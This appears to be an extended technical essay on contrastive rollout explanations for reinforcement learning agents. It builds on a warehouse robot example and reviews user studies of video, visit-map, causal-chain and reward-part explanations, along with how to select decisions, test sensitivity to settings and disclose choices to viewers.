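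However, a video doesn't show how much an event matters to the agent. If a fall subtracted 1 point instead of 100, the ramp would return 12.2 on average and the corridor would be the wrong choice, but the video would look the same. A video can also leave out invisible parts of the state, such as the robot's battery charge.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared video with shorter explanations. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as soon as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

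| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Image marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The reward chart helped with only one goal, losing a life, where people were right 50.5 per cent of the time. This was the only goal with negative rewards. The other three all produced positive rewards, and the chart showed how much reward the agent expected and when, but not what the reward was for. A chart that separated rewards by source might have worked better.

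Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. They often thought the dot-eating agent was pursuing pills and ghosts, probably because the two strategies overlap. The study also showed no foils, so it supports using video to show what an agent is pursuing, but doesn't test using it to compare two actions.

### Maps of expected visits

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, replace the sequence of states with a map of how often the agent expects to visit each one. The map H(s, a) covers taking action a in state s and everything that follows, with later visits discounted like rewards. The program learns the map alongside the Q-values. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, the program makes the update

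H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is a standard rule for learning Q-values, except that it records a visit instead of the reward.

Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that entry's state and action, then adding up the results, therefore gives Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if the program stores both the map and the Q-values in tables that start at zero. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random weights, but the networks still learned informative maps.

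To compare two actions, the program subtracts one map from the other:

G(s, a, b) = H(s, a) − H(s, b).

If the program keeps the robot on the ramp, the corridor map has a 1 for each of its 12 steps. The ramp map has a 1 for each of the first three steps, 0.9 for each of the last three and 0.1 for the state "fallen". Subtracting the ramp map from the corridor map leaves large positive values along the corridor and large negative values along the ramp, but only −0.1 for the fall. Multiplying by the rewards turns that −0.1 into +10 in the corridor's favour, the largest entry on the map. The plain map is therefore good for showing where the robot would go, and the weighted map for showing why this matters.

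Both maps lose the order of events. They don't show that the fall comes at the third step. When Yau and colleagues mapped a taxi's expected route, the journeys to the passenger and to the destination overlapped.

A builder with a simulator can also make a map by counting visits in rollouts. This simulated map shows what would happen, which can differ from what the agent's values are based on, as shown in the learned map. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its learned map overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing cards too early. Similarly, after the warehouse repairs the ramp, the robot's learned map would still have 0.1 for the fall, while a simulated map would have 0.02. A viewer could compare the two maps to see which expectation was out of date.

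The map has to be learned during training. Yau and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the finished Q-values, because two different routes can have the same value. The method also works best when there are few enough states to draw. For larger problems, they suggest mapping concepts instead of states, such as how often future chess positions will contain a pinned piece.

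### Named concepts and events

Van der Waa and colleagues use classifiers to translate states into concepts. Each classifier answers a yes-or-no question about a state, such as whether the agent is next to a trap. A second function predicts the outcomes of an action, such as reaching the goal or ending up in the forest, and the builder marks each outcome as good or bad. The program translates every step of both branches and puts the results into a sentence template.

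There are two ways to reduce this to a contrast. The *relative complement* keeps what happens under the agent's policy but not under the foil. The *symmetric difference* also keeps what happens under the foil but not under the agent's policy.

At the fork, the agent's choice produces the events "corridor" and "delivery". If the program collects events from enough rollouts, the foil produces "ramp", "delivery" and "fall". The relative complement is then just "corridor", which doesn't explain the choice, because the agent took the corridor to avoid the fall, and the fall occurs only in the foil. The symmetric difference includes the fall. The relative complement is enough when the agent acts to gain something, but it fails when the agent acts to prevent something.

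Both versions remove "delivery" because it happens on both routes, even though delivery by the ramp is faster but less reliable. They also give the same result before and after the ramp repair, because a set records only whether an event happens. Adding counts and times solves both problems. For 100 trips on each route, the summary could list 100 deliveries at step 12 for the corridor. For the ramp, it could list 90 deliveries at step 6 and 10 falls at step 3.

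Like world models, these classifiers may be less accurate for the foil if trained only on the agent's ordinary experience, so the builder should also check them on foil rollouts.

### Causal chains

A list of events doesn't show how one leads to another. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, show these connections in a graph of variables, where each arrow means that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. A person draws the graph, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

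To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the beginning and the end. To explain why the agent didn't take another action, it traces the chain for that action too and reports the differences. In an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, someone asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The program's answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The agent has one depot, and the best number according to the learned equations is three.

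Madumal and colleagues tested this on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.9 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
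| Variables relevant to the action | 9.0 |
| None, only the clips | 8.5 |

People who saw the simpler causal chains did significantly better than those who saw only the relevant variables or no explanation. People who saw the more detailed chains did not do significantly better than either of those groups. None of the explanations significantly changed people's trust in the agent.

The main weakness is that the explanation can't include a cause that is missing from the graph. If nobody drew an arrow from a wet floor to a fall, the explanation will leave out the wet floor. The learned effects can also be inaccurate. When Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action, the predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time in a simplified version of StarCraft II but only about 57 per cent for a two-legged walking robot. A builder with a simulator can test an arrow directly,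 for example by drying the floor and counting the falls again.

### Reward parts

Most designers build a reward from several terms, and each term can have its own total. The Q-value is then the sum of its parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

For rollouts, the program only has to keep a separate running total for each term. The table shows the averages for the two trips.

| Part of the return | Corridor | Ramp | Corridor's advantage |
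|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Time | −12 | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| Falls | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

This is the clearest summary of the robot's choice. The corridor loses 6.3 points because it is slower, but gains 10 by avoiding falls and 2 by delivering more reliably.

Leaving the row for falls out of the summary reverses the result. The corridor's total becomes 20 − 12 = 8 and the ramp's becomes 18 − 5.7 = 12.3, so the ramp seems better by 4.3 points even though every number shown is correct. This can easily happen by accident, for example if the warehouse tracks deliveries and delivery times but keeps accident reports in another system.

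Merging rows can also mislead. If the builder combines deliveries and falls into one "trip result" row, the corridor gets 20 and the ramp gets 8. The totals are right, but the viewer can't tell whether the robot on the ramp has accidents or just fails to deliver some of its parcels.

The parts can also come from the agent's own expectations. Amitai and colleagues built their driving agents with a separate network output for each type of positive reward, which requires planning for the explanation before training. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the agent unchanged and uses rollouts of the finished agent to train a second network that predicts each part of the return. Some rollouts start with an action chosen for exploration, so that the network also learns about alternatives.

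One agent picks the picture quality for the next few seconds of an online video. It gains reward for high quality and loses reward when the quality changes or the video stalls. The agent chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another that looked almost the same. A standard method that lists the most influential inputs gave much the same list for both situations and both actions. The separate predictions for each part of the reward showed that high quality would probably make the video stall in the first situation but not in the second.

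Reward parts are available only if the reward has meaningful terms. If the reward is a single score from a neural network, the builder has to use events instead.

The shortest numerical summary is a single total. *Know your Trajectory* compares runs by their total reward, their length and a score for how important their states are. In one of its tests, a jointed arm has to swing up as fast as possible, and every alternative to the selected run took longer. That result is clear because only speed matters there. At the fork, though, the corridor is better by total reward and the ramp is better by length, and neither number is enough to explain the conflict.

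### Video and reward parts together

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people understand an agent better from COViz videos, from bar charts of the reward's components, or from both. Participants watched three driving agents in four situations each, then judged which of two things, such as driving fast or changing lanes, an agent prioritized.

The first study had 115 participants after exclusions. Each saw one type of explanation, except for a control group that saw the agent drive without any explanation. The second study had 49 participants after exclusions, and each saw all three types.

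| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz video | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining video and bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while the two didn't differ significantly from each other. This makes sense because the video shows what happens and the bars show how much the agent values it.

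Some of the combined display's improvement may come from its extra bars. It apparently included bars for both the foil and the agent's choice, while the bars-only display covered only the agent's choice. The paper also reports that both single explanations beat guessing, but its example question has two possible answers, so guessing should give about 0.50. The differences between the groups are more informative than the scores themselves.

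People didn't notice how much the combination helped them. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the video first and 26 ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suspect it was too much to take in at once. Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 for every type of explanation, with no significant differences.

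### Summaries written by language models

A language model can summarize rollouts in a few sentences and decide which rollouts to run. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that uses one for both tasks to explain the behaviour of simulated cars in traffic.

When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model first receives a written description of the drive. It can then have the simulator add a car, remove one, make one act differently at a certain time, or report what a car was doing. The simulator runs the change and returns the results as text, including the car's rewards, and the model drafts an explanation. After up to ten rounds, the model writes a final version from all the information collected.

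In *TalkToAgent* the user describes the alternative, but here the model chooses it. Some of its queries also go beyond contrastive rollouts because they change the situation instead of the action, for example by removing another car. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V3 explained that a car had moved left to avoid another car merging into its path. It cited one simulation in which the car stayed in its lane and had to slow down, and another in which the second car didn't merge and the first didn't need to change lanes.

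Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. For comparison, each model also explained the drive without access to the simulator. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with explanations the researchers had written. It also used the models' explanations to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. Without any explanation, it got 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions right.

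| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but prediction of the next action got worse for three. The standard errors for the predictions are about 10 percentage points, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

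The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers reported the draft that the same grader scored highest for correctness and preference combined. The version without a simulator had no series of drafts to choose from, so some of the gain in correctness may come from this selection.

The evaluation involved no people, and the grader's scores may differ from the ones people would give. The grader often gave low marks to explanations that left out exact times and distances, but Gyevnár and colleagues note that people may find these details unnecessary. Newer models have overtaken all six and would probably write better summaries, but we still need tests with people to find out whether the summaries help.

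A written summary is also easy to slant. "The ramp is dangerous" and "the ramp usually saves six steps" are both true, but they suggest different choices. It is safer to have an ordinary program calculate the reward parts and the odds, and to use the language model only to put them into words. Each sentence should also link to the rollouts that support it, so the viewer can check it.

### Showing only the differences

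Summaries could be shorter still if they left out everything the two branches have in common. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea with descriptions of how an agent moves through a maze. Participants memorized the simple rule that a character called Alice followed, then used a decision tree to predict the agent's next move. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every case, while a contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise read "same as Alice".

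Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such tasks.

| Size of the two trees | Result |
|---|---|
| Both small | People found the complete tree easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | People were faster with the complete tree and found it easier |
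| Both large | People were faster with the complete tree |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference |

The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was about half the size. Accuracy was high for both types and didn't differ significantly. Almost everyone remembered Alice's rule when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. Narayanan and colleagues suggest keeping the rule in mind may have taken extra effort. They also think showing only differences might help when the complete account is too large to understand, but they didn't test accounts of that size.

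These trees described whole policies, whereas a contrastive rollout can keep both branches on the screen, so viewers have less to remember. Still, the study is a good reason not to show only the differences when the full account is short. In the robot's table, the last column shows that the corridor gains 2 points from deliveries. Without the other columns, the viewer couldn't tell whether the robot delivers nine times out of ten by the ramp or almost never.

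### One decision at every level

An experiment in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) shows how much the level of detail can matter. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 points for each point of health it gains or loses.

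The agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 games by walking into lava. Lava ends the game without penalty, whereas starving to death subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point. Just before entering the lava, the agent was at full health 57 per cent of the time, but it was almost always low on food, water or energy. In 72 per cent of cases, it expected a negative return from continuing.

Losing health lowers the agent's return even if it regains the health later, because it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, losing one health point now and regaining it 49 steps later changes the return by −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁴⁹ = −0.04.

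The study didn't test any displays, so the following table only illustrates what viewers might see. In this example, the fact is entering the lava and the foil is staying away from it. The agent is at full health but can't reach any food or further achievements, and would lose all nine health points by starving.

| Display | Agent enters the lava | Agent stays away | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
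| Video | A healthy agent walks into lava | The agent keeps exploring | The agent made a blunder |
| Visit map | One lava square and nothing after it | Many squares of grass and stone | The agent gave up a long future for nothing |
| Events | Enters lava, game ends | Runs out of food, loses health, game ends | Both choices end badly |
| Causal chain | Lava ends the game, so health can't fall | Hunger lowers health, which lowers the reward | Ending the game avoids a penalty |
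| Reward parts | Achievements 0, health 0, death 0 | Achievements 0, health −0.9, death 0 | Starving costs points and dying doesn't |

A developer who saw only the video might try to make the agent better at recognising lava. The reward parts are evidence that the reward itself is at fault, but they would be hard to understand without the video or the events, because the numbers don't show that lava is involved.

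The row for death contains only zeros, but it is the clearest sign that the designers forgot to penalize death. A program that hides all-zero rows would remove it.

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, and it stopped ending its games in the lava. This supports the explanation that the original reward caused the deaths, but doesn't prove that it caused all of them, because a penalty would also teach an agent to avoid falling into lava by accident. In 28 per cent of cases, the original agent didn't predict a negative return just before it entered the lava, so some of those deaths may have been accidents.

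### Choosing categories and moving between levels

The builder should take categories from two sources. The terms of the reward function show what the agent was trained to pursue, so the summary should include all of them, even those that are zero in both branches. The people who work with the agent can add events that matter to them but aren't in the reward, such as blocking a doorway. The summary should report these events as counts rather than points, because they don't affect the agent's reward.

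The parts must add up to the full return, so an "other" row should hold whatever is left. If this row differs between the two branches by more than the totals do, the summary could point to the wrong action. At the fork, if falls have no row of their own, the "other" row is −10 for the ramp and 0 for the corridor. That gap of 10 is larger than the corridor's lead of 5.7, so the builder has to break the row down and list falls separately.

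The builder also needs to use the same categories for both branches and, as with the foil and the stopping rule, fix them in advance. If a new category is needed later, the builder should recalculate both branches and tell the viewer about the change. A category is too broad if it combines events that would lead the viewer to different decisions. For example, a manager would repair the ramp after a fall but change the schedule after a late delivery, so these events shouldn't share a row.

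Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages, rather than showing every level at once, and letting viewers control how much they see. This might keep the accuracy of the combined display without overwhelming them. The design is reasonable but unproven, since they left it for future work.

For the robot, the first screen could show the table of reward parts with one sentence below it: "The corridor is slower, but one in ten ramp trips ends in a fall." Clicking the fall rate would play a video of a trip that ends in a fall, and pausing the video would open the full state at that step. The links should also work in the other direction, so someone watching the fall can see which row of the table it affects.

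An engineer looking for an unknown fault should start with the videos rather than the table, because a table can only contain problems that somebody expected. Most other viewers will probably look only at the first screen, so it must include anything that could reverse their conclusion.

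## Selecting the decisions to explain and testing the explanation

A viewer has time to watch only a few of the thousands of decisions a delivery robot makes in a day. COViz simulates an alternative for every state its agent passes through, but participants in its user studies saw four decisions per agent. The choice of those four can mislead people even when every clip is accurate.

Amitai and Amir (2021) ran into this problem twice in *I Don't Think So*, the paper that introduced DISAGREEMENTS, when they summarized each agent with five clips. In Frogger, a game where a frog crosses a road and a river, some viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, although it scored about twice as much as the others. The researchers attribute this to a single clip in which the frog leaps between logs. In a driving test, a car trained to keep its distance from others happened to be in the bottom lane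 in every clip, so people had trouble telling it from a car trained to drive in that lane.

### Letting the viewer pick, or picking at random

If a viewer asks about a particular decision, the builder should explain that one. Viewers can also make requests to test a suspicion. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a program that lets people use drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, then finds matching clips in a library of recorded behaviour. Thirteen graduate students used either this program or a fixed list of 40 clips to work out what made a simulated car suddenly try to hit other cars.

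Four of the eight students who could request clips gave the exact cause in their final answer, compared with one of the five who had the fixed list. The fixed-list group had made better first guesses, but three of the five later dropped the right answer for a vaguer one. Several complained that they couldn't request the clips they needed to check their ideas. This result is only suggestive because the groups were so small, and the clips showed no alternative actions. Viewers also can't request what they haven't thought of, so the builder still needs a rule for picking other decisions.

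The simplest rule is to draw decisions at random from ordinary runs. Common situations appear often in such a sample, so it shows the agent's typical behaviour. Random sampling is also the only fair way to estimate how often the agent chooses badly. But most decisions are uninteresting. A corridor trip has 12 steps and only the first is at the fork, so four decisions drawn from separate trips would include one at the fork only 29 per cent of the time.

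Amitai and colleagues repeated their main COViz study with decisions sampled this way. When the sampled states were informative, the video, the reward bars and the combination of the two all helped, with no significant difference between them. When the states were less informative, people who saw only the video or only the bars did no better than guessing, but the combination still helped. A poor selection of decisions can therefore make a good display useless, and a user study with one set of decisions is weak evidence of how the display will work with another.

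### Picking by how much depends on the choice

Other rules look for decisions where the choice matters. HIGHLIGHTS, an older method for summarising an agent's behaviour in video clips, ranks states by their Q-values. Amitai and Amir used a version that scores a state s by the gap between the two best actions:

Im(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

At the fork, this gives 8 − 7 = 1, because waiting ranks second. If the robot can also pause in the corridor, every step there gets the same score, and the fork doesn't stand out. In COViz, large gaps caused the opposite problem because they picked out states where the agent immediately undid the foil.

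Amitai and Amir point out that two agents may each consider the other's action a serious mistake and still end up in the same place a few steps later, for example after overtaking a car on different sides. They therefore proposed scoring a decision by where its branches end. COViz adapts this *last-state importance* to a single agent:

Im(sᵢ) = |V(sᵖᵢ₊ₖ) − V(s^q ᵢ₊ₖ)|.

Here sᵢ is the state where the agent decides, sᵖᵢ₊ₖ and s^qᵢ₊ₖ are the states it reaches k steps later under the fact p and the foil q, and V is the agent's own state value. The program ranks the recorded decisions by this score and shows the highest-scoring ones. It also limits how many states two clips may share, so that the viewer doesn't see the same scene repeatedly.

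The formula leaves out the rewards the agent collects on the way. The table compares the formula with the difference in total return for k = 7.

| Foil at the fork | Last-state score | Corridor's return minus the foil's |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for one step | 15 − 14 = 1 | 1 |
| One step towards the ramp, then back | 15 − 13 = 2 | 2 |
| Ramp trip | 15 − 0 = 15 | 5.7 |
| Ramp trip after the repair | 15 − 0 = 15 | −3.7 |

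The score of 15 draws attention to the ramp, but it is the same before and after the repair, even though the robot is right in only one of those cases. Leaving out rewards matters less on the highway, where they arrive steadily.

A better score is the signed difference in simulated return between the agent's choice and the alternative. The builder can then show the decisions where the agent's choice did best against the alternative and those where it did worst. Ranking by the agent's own value estimates can't reliably separate these two groups, because an agent that misjudges a situation may also rate it as unimportant.

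*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gives a language model written descriptions of 50 complete runs and asks it to summarise the agent's behaviour, which reduces the dependence on a few clips. People who read these summaries identified agents as well as or better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. A summary of habits could help a builder find decisions worth simulating, though it doesn't explain individual choices.

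### Which demonstrations reveal a worse agent

The best evidence on selection comes from an experiment on updates to an agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls on a board with lava. After each of five rounds, the program proposed a new policy from six trained in advance, choosing the nearby policy that best matched the person's corrections. Some proposed policies were worse than the old one, and the researchers told participants that this could happen.

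One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. They saw either the board they had just given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers then checked each decision against the policies' average scores on 18 boards.

People who saw the most different board made the best decisions overall, mainly because they did better on harmful updates. They made the right choice on these 72.7 per cent of the time, against 42.0 per cent for people who saw the feedback board. The feedback board was better for the narrower question of whether an update had improved play on that same board. For helpful updates, people who saw it answered this correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, against 77.7 per cent for people who saw the most different board.

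The same trade-off applies to contrastive rollouts. Someone who asks about this morning's trip needs to see that trip, while someone deciding whether to trust the robot needs to see the decisions where its choice makes the most difference. Solomon and colleagues measured that difference with the true score instead of the agent's own values, so the decisions they selected could reveal a bad policy.

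Picking the biggest difference can also give a false impression. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the 18th. The update is better on average, but the selected board would show the loss. The builder should therefore add clips of a few randomly chosen decisions and label each clip as random or extreme. The experiment used a small artificial world and compared whole policies, so it supports this advice only indirectly.

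### Changing one setting at a time

Even a decision worth explaining can look right or wrong depending on the alternative, the time span and the level of detail used in the simulation. The builder can check for this before anyone sees the explanation.

1. Write down the reference settings and the conclusion they support.
2. Choose at least two decisions for the test, one that the agent is known to have got right and one that it is known to have got wrong.
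3. Change one setting and leave the others alone.
4. Record which action now looks better, and by how much.
5. Mark every change that reverses the conclusion. Either give a reason for the reference setting that doesn't depend on the result, or show the viewer both versions.
6. Repeat with pairs of changes that are likely to interact.

For the robot, the reference is a complete ramp trip, enforced for two steps. Both branches run to their end, there are enough simulations to give accurate averages, and the summary includes every part of the reward. The robot made the right decision with the original ramp but the wrong one with the repaired ramp, because the robot's values are out of date. Each cell gives the corridor's score and then the foil's.

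| Setting changed | Original ramp | Repaired ramp |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 8 and 2.3: robot right | 8 and 11.7: robot wrong |
| Foil: waiting for one step | 8 and 7 | 8 and 7 **Reversed** |
| Hold length: one step | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 **Reversed** |
| Horizon: 3 steps | −3 and −13 | −3 and −5 **Reversed** |
| Horizon: 7 steps | −7 and 2.3 **Reversed** | −7 and 11.7 |
| Pairing: separate crowds for each branch | 4 and −1.3 | 4 and 7.7 |
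| Runs: five per branch | **Reversed** 59% of the time | **Reversed** 10% of the time |
| Summary: leave out falls | 8 and 12.3 **Reversed** | 8 and 13.7 |
| Summary: leave out time | 20 and 8 | 20 and 17.6 **Reversed** |

The row on pairing adds the crowd that blocks the delivery door half the time. Each of the other changes reverses the message for at least one of the two ramps. A builder who tested only the original ramp would conclude that waiting, a one-step hold, a three-step horizon and a summary without time were all safe, but each hides the robot's mistake at the repaired ramp. The test therefore needs a decision that the agent got wrong. If the builder doesn't know of one, they can create one by changing the simulator after training, as the repair does here.

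Pairing seems to make little difference only because the other settings include many runs. If the viewer sees a single pair of trips at the repaired ramp, the corridor looks better 2 per cent of the time with a shared crowd and 26.5 per cent of the time with separate crowds. Testing one change at a time misses such combinations. Testing every combination is rarely practical, but the number of runs is worth testing in combination with each of the other settings.

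The table also counts only reversals. Comparing the corridor with waiting, rather than with the original ramp, still favors the robot's choice but shrinks its advantage from 5.7 points to 1, so a viewer might reasonably conclude that the decision hardly matters.

### Settings that always favour the agent

Four changes in the table make the robot win whatever the state of the ramp. Two of them follow from COViz's defaults, which use the second-best action as the foil (here, waiting) and force it for only one step. A designer who keeps the defaults can therefore end up with an explanation that never shows the agent chose badly.

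Another accident is more likely when the designer already trusts the agent. If the first video of the repaired ramp shows the robot losing, the designer may suspect a fault in the simulation and adjust the settings until the result looks sensible. Any of the four changes would produce that result, and a dishonest designer would make one deliberately.

A designer can mislead viewers even more easily by picking which decisions to show. If an agent chooses badly one time in ten, a random sample of four decisions contains no mistakes 66 per cent of the time. A viewer who sees four good decisions therefore can't tell whether they were sampled fairly or the designer threw away every sample with a mistake in it.

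*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about counterfactual explanations more generally. Even when outsiders have a lot of information, cherry-picking can look just like ordinary variation. Reproducing the result with the stated procedure doesn't prove that the designer followed that procedure the first time, or that they didn't leave out other explanations they had considered. The paper therefore argues for setting limits in advance on how people specify, generate and report explanations.

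For contrastive rollouts, the designer should record the settings and the rule for picking decisions before running any simulations, and give the record to someone outside the team. The record should use a rule, such as "run both trips to their end", wherever a fixed number, such as "run 12 steps", would be arbitrary. The designer should also commit to reporting every decision the rule selects, including the embarrassing ones. Better still, the outsider could draw any decisions that are to be chosen at random.

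Fixing the settings in advance prevents a designer from adjusting them to suit the result, but the settings can still be unfair. A company could commit to the second-best foil and a one-step hold, follow its plan exactly, and never reveal a mistake like the one at the repaired ramp. So the plan also needs to pass the test with a known mistake.

### Testing viewers

The table shows which action has the higher score, but real viewers may not read a display that way. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend testing what people can do with an explanation and compare several tasks. Three kinds of task suit contrastive rollouts.

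**Predictions of the agent's next choices** are easy to score, but people can often guess the answer, and the explanation mustn't give it away. The questions should therefore use new situations. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned how two robots behave and then predicted their actions in environments they hadn't seen. After showing a viewer the fork, an evaluator could ask what a robot with up-to-date values would do if the ramp's risk of a fall were one in 100, and if it were one in five. The robot would take the ramp in the first case and the corridor in the second. Someone who has learned only that the robot avoids ramps will get the first case wrong.

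COViz's participants said which of two things an agent preferred more strongly. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had set the agent's rewards. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a shorter, earlier account of the method, also let people answer that the agent was indifferent. If COViz's participants also had that option, guessing would be right a third of the time, and the 0.42 they scored with COViz videos alone would be above chance. With only two options, guessing would be right half the time, and the same score would be below chance.

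To test whether people can spot a bad decision, the builder mixes good decisions with known mistakes, shows the rollouts for each, and asks which choices were wrong. The builder then has to score the two kinds separately, because someone who approves everything will get half the answers right on an even mix without catching any mistakes. The researchers found the 42 per cent in Solomon's experiment only because they separated harmful updates from helpful ones.

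Each person also has to answer enough questions that a good score is unlikely to come from guessing. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 31 per cent chance of getting at least three out of four right, but only a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. Towers and colleagues asked four questions per explanation in their Ms. Pac-Man study and write that they would consider asking more next time.

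*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, since almost any explanation may please people more than none. It suggests comparing the explanation with a *placebic* one, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information. For the robot, this could be a video of the corridor trip with the caption "The robot took the corridor because it expected a better result."

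### Why satisfaction ratings aren't enough

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations on 189 people who were learning when Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. One group read useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read placebic explanations, which said only that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most benefits. A third group got the right answers without any explanation.

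On a later test without help, the group with useful explanations was off by an average of 2.52 years per answer, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebic ones, but not significantly smaller than no explanations. People who had useful explanations still earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either other group. Satisfaction with the AI assistant was statistically equivalent for useful and placebic explanations and was almost uncorrelated with people's errors (r = −0.07).

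Two studies of reinforcement learning agents show the same gap.

| Study | Displays compared | Test result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | Most different board / feedback board | 72.7% / 42.0% right on harmful updates | Satisfaction 4.90 / 4.98 |
| Towers and colleagues | Video of later play / sentence about the next action | 53.0% / 28.7% of goals identified | Own understanding 3.56 / 3.50 out of 5 |

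Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy for some displays. When Towers's participants saw an image of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, they were right less often than chance, but they were confident or very confident in 47 per cent of their answers. With the sentence about the next action, only 21 per cent of the very confident answers were right. Confidence tended to rise with accuracy for the video, so it may be a better guide when the display is informative. In the first COViz study, the group with no explanation did worst on the test and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences in ratings were not significant.

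Ratings do sometimes agree with measured understanding. In the coffee experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who saw the images of the state the agent needed were more accurate and more satisfied. In Shymanski's pension study, people who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39). But in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a summary of how several agents coordinate helped people answer questions, while their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. A builder can use ratings to check whether a display is annoying or confusing, but has to measure understanding separately.

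### A disclosure to accompany the rollout

Viewers can't take the choices behind a rollout into account unless someone tells them what those choices were. A short note can cover all of them. For the original fork, without the crowd, it could read:

We explained this decision because a warehouse manager asked about it. The alternative is a full trip over the ramp, as the manager suggested. We made the robot take the first two steps, and then its own policy took over. Trips on both routes run until the robot delivers or falls, which takes up to 12 steps. We simulated 1,000 trips on each route, with falls as the only chance events, and the ten trips shown on screen for each route match the long-run odds. The summary covers deliveries, time and falls, which make up the robot's entire reward. We built the simulator by hand and took the risk of a fall, one in ten, from the warehouse's records.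 We chose these settings before running any simulations, and an outside reviewer has a copy. The ramp would look better if the trips stopped between steps 6 and 11, if the summary left out falls, or if you saw only a few trips and none ended in a fall. The explanation doesn't show how the robot's network arrived at its choice.

The line on what would change the result comes from the table of changed settings, so the builder can fill it in only after running the test. If the whole note doesn't fit beside the video, that line and the one about the alternative should stay on screen, and the rest can go behind a link.
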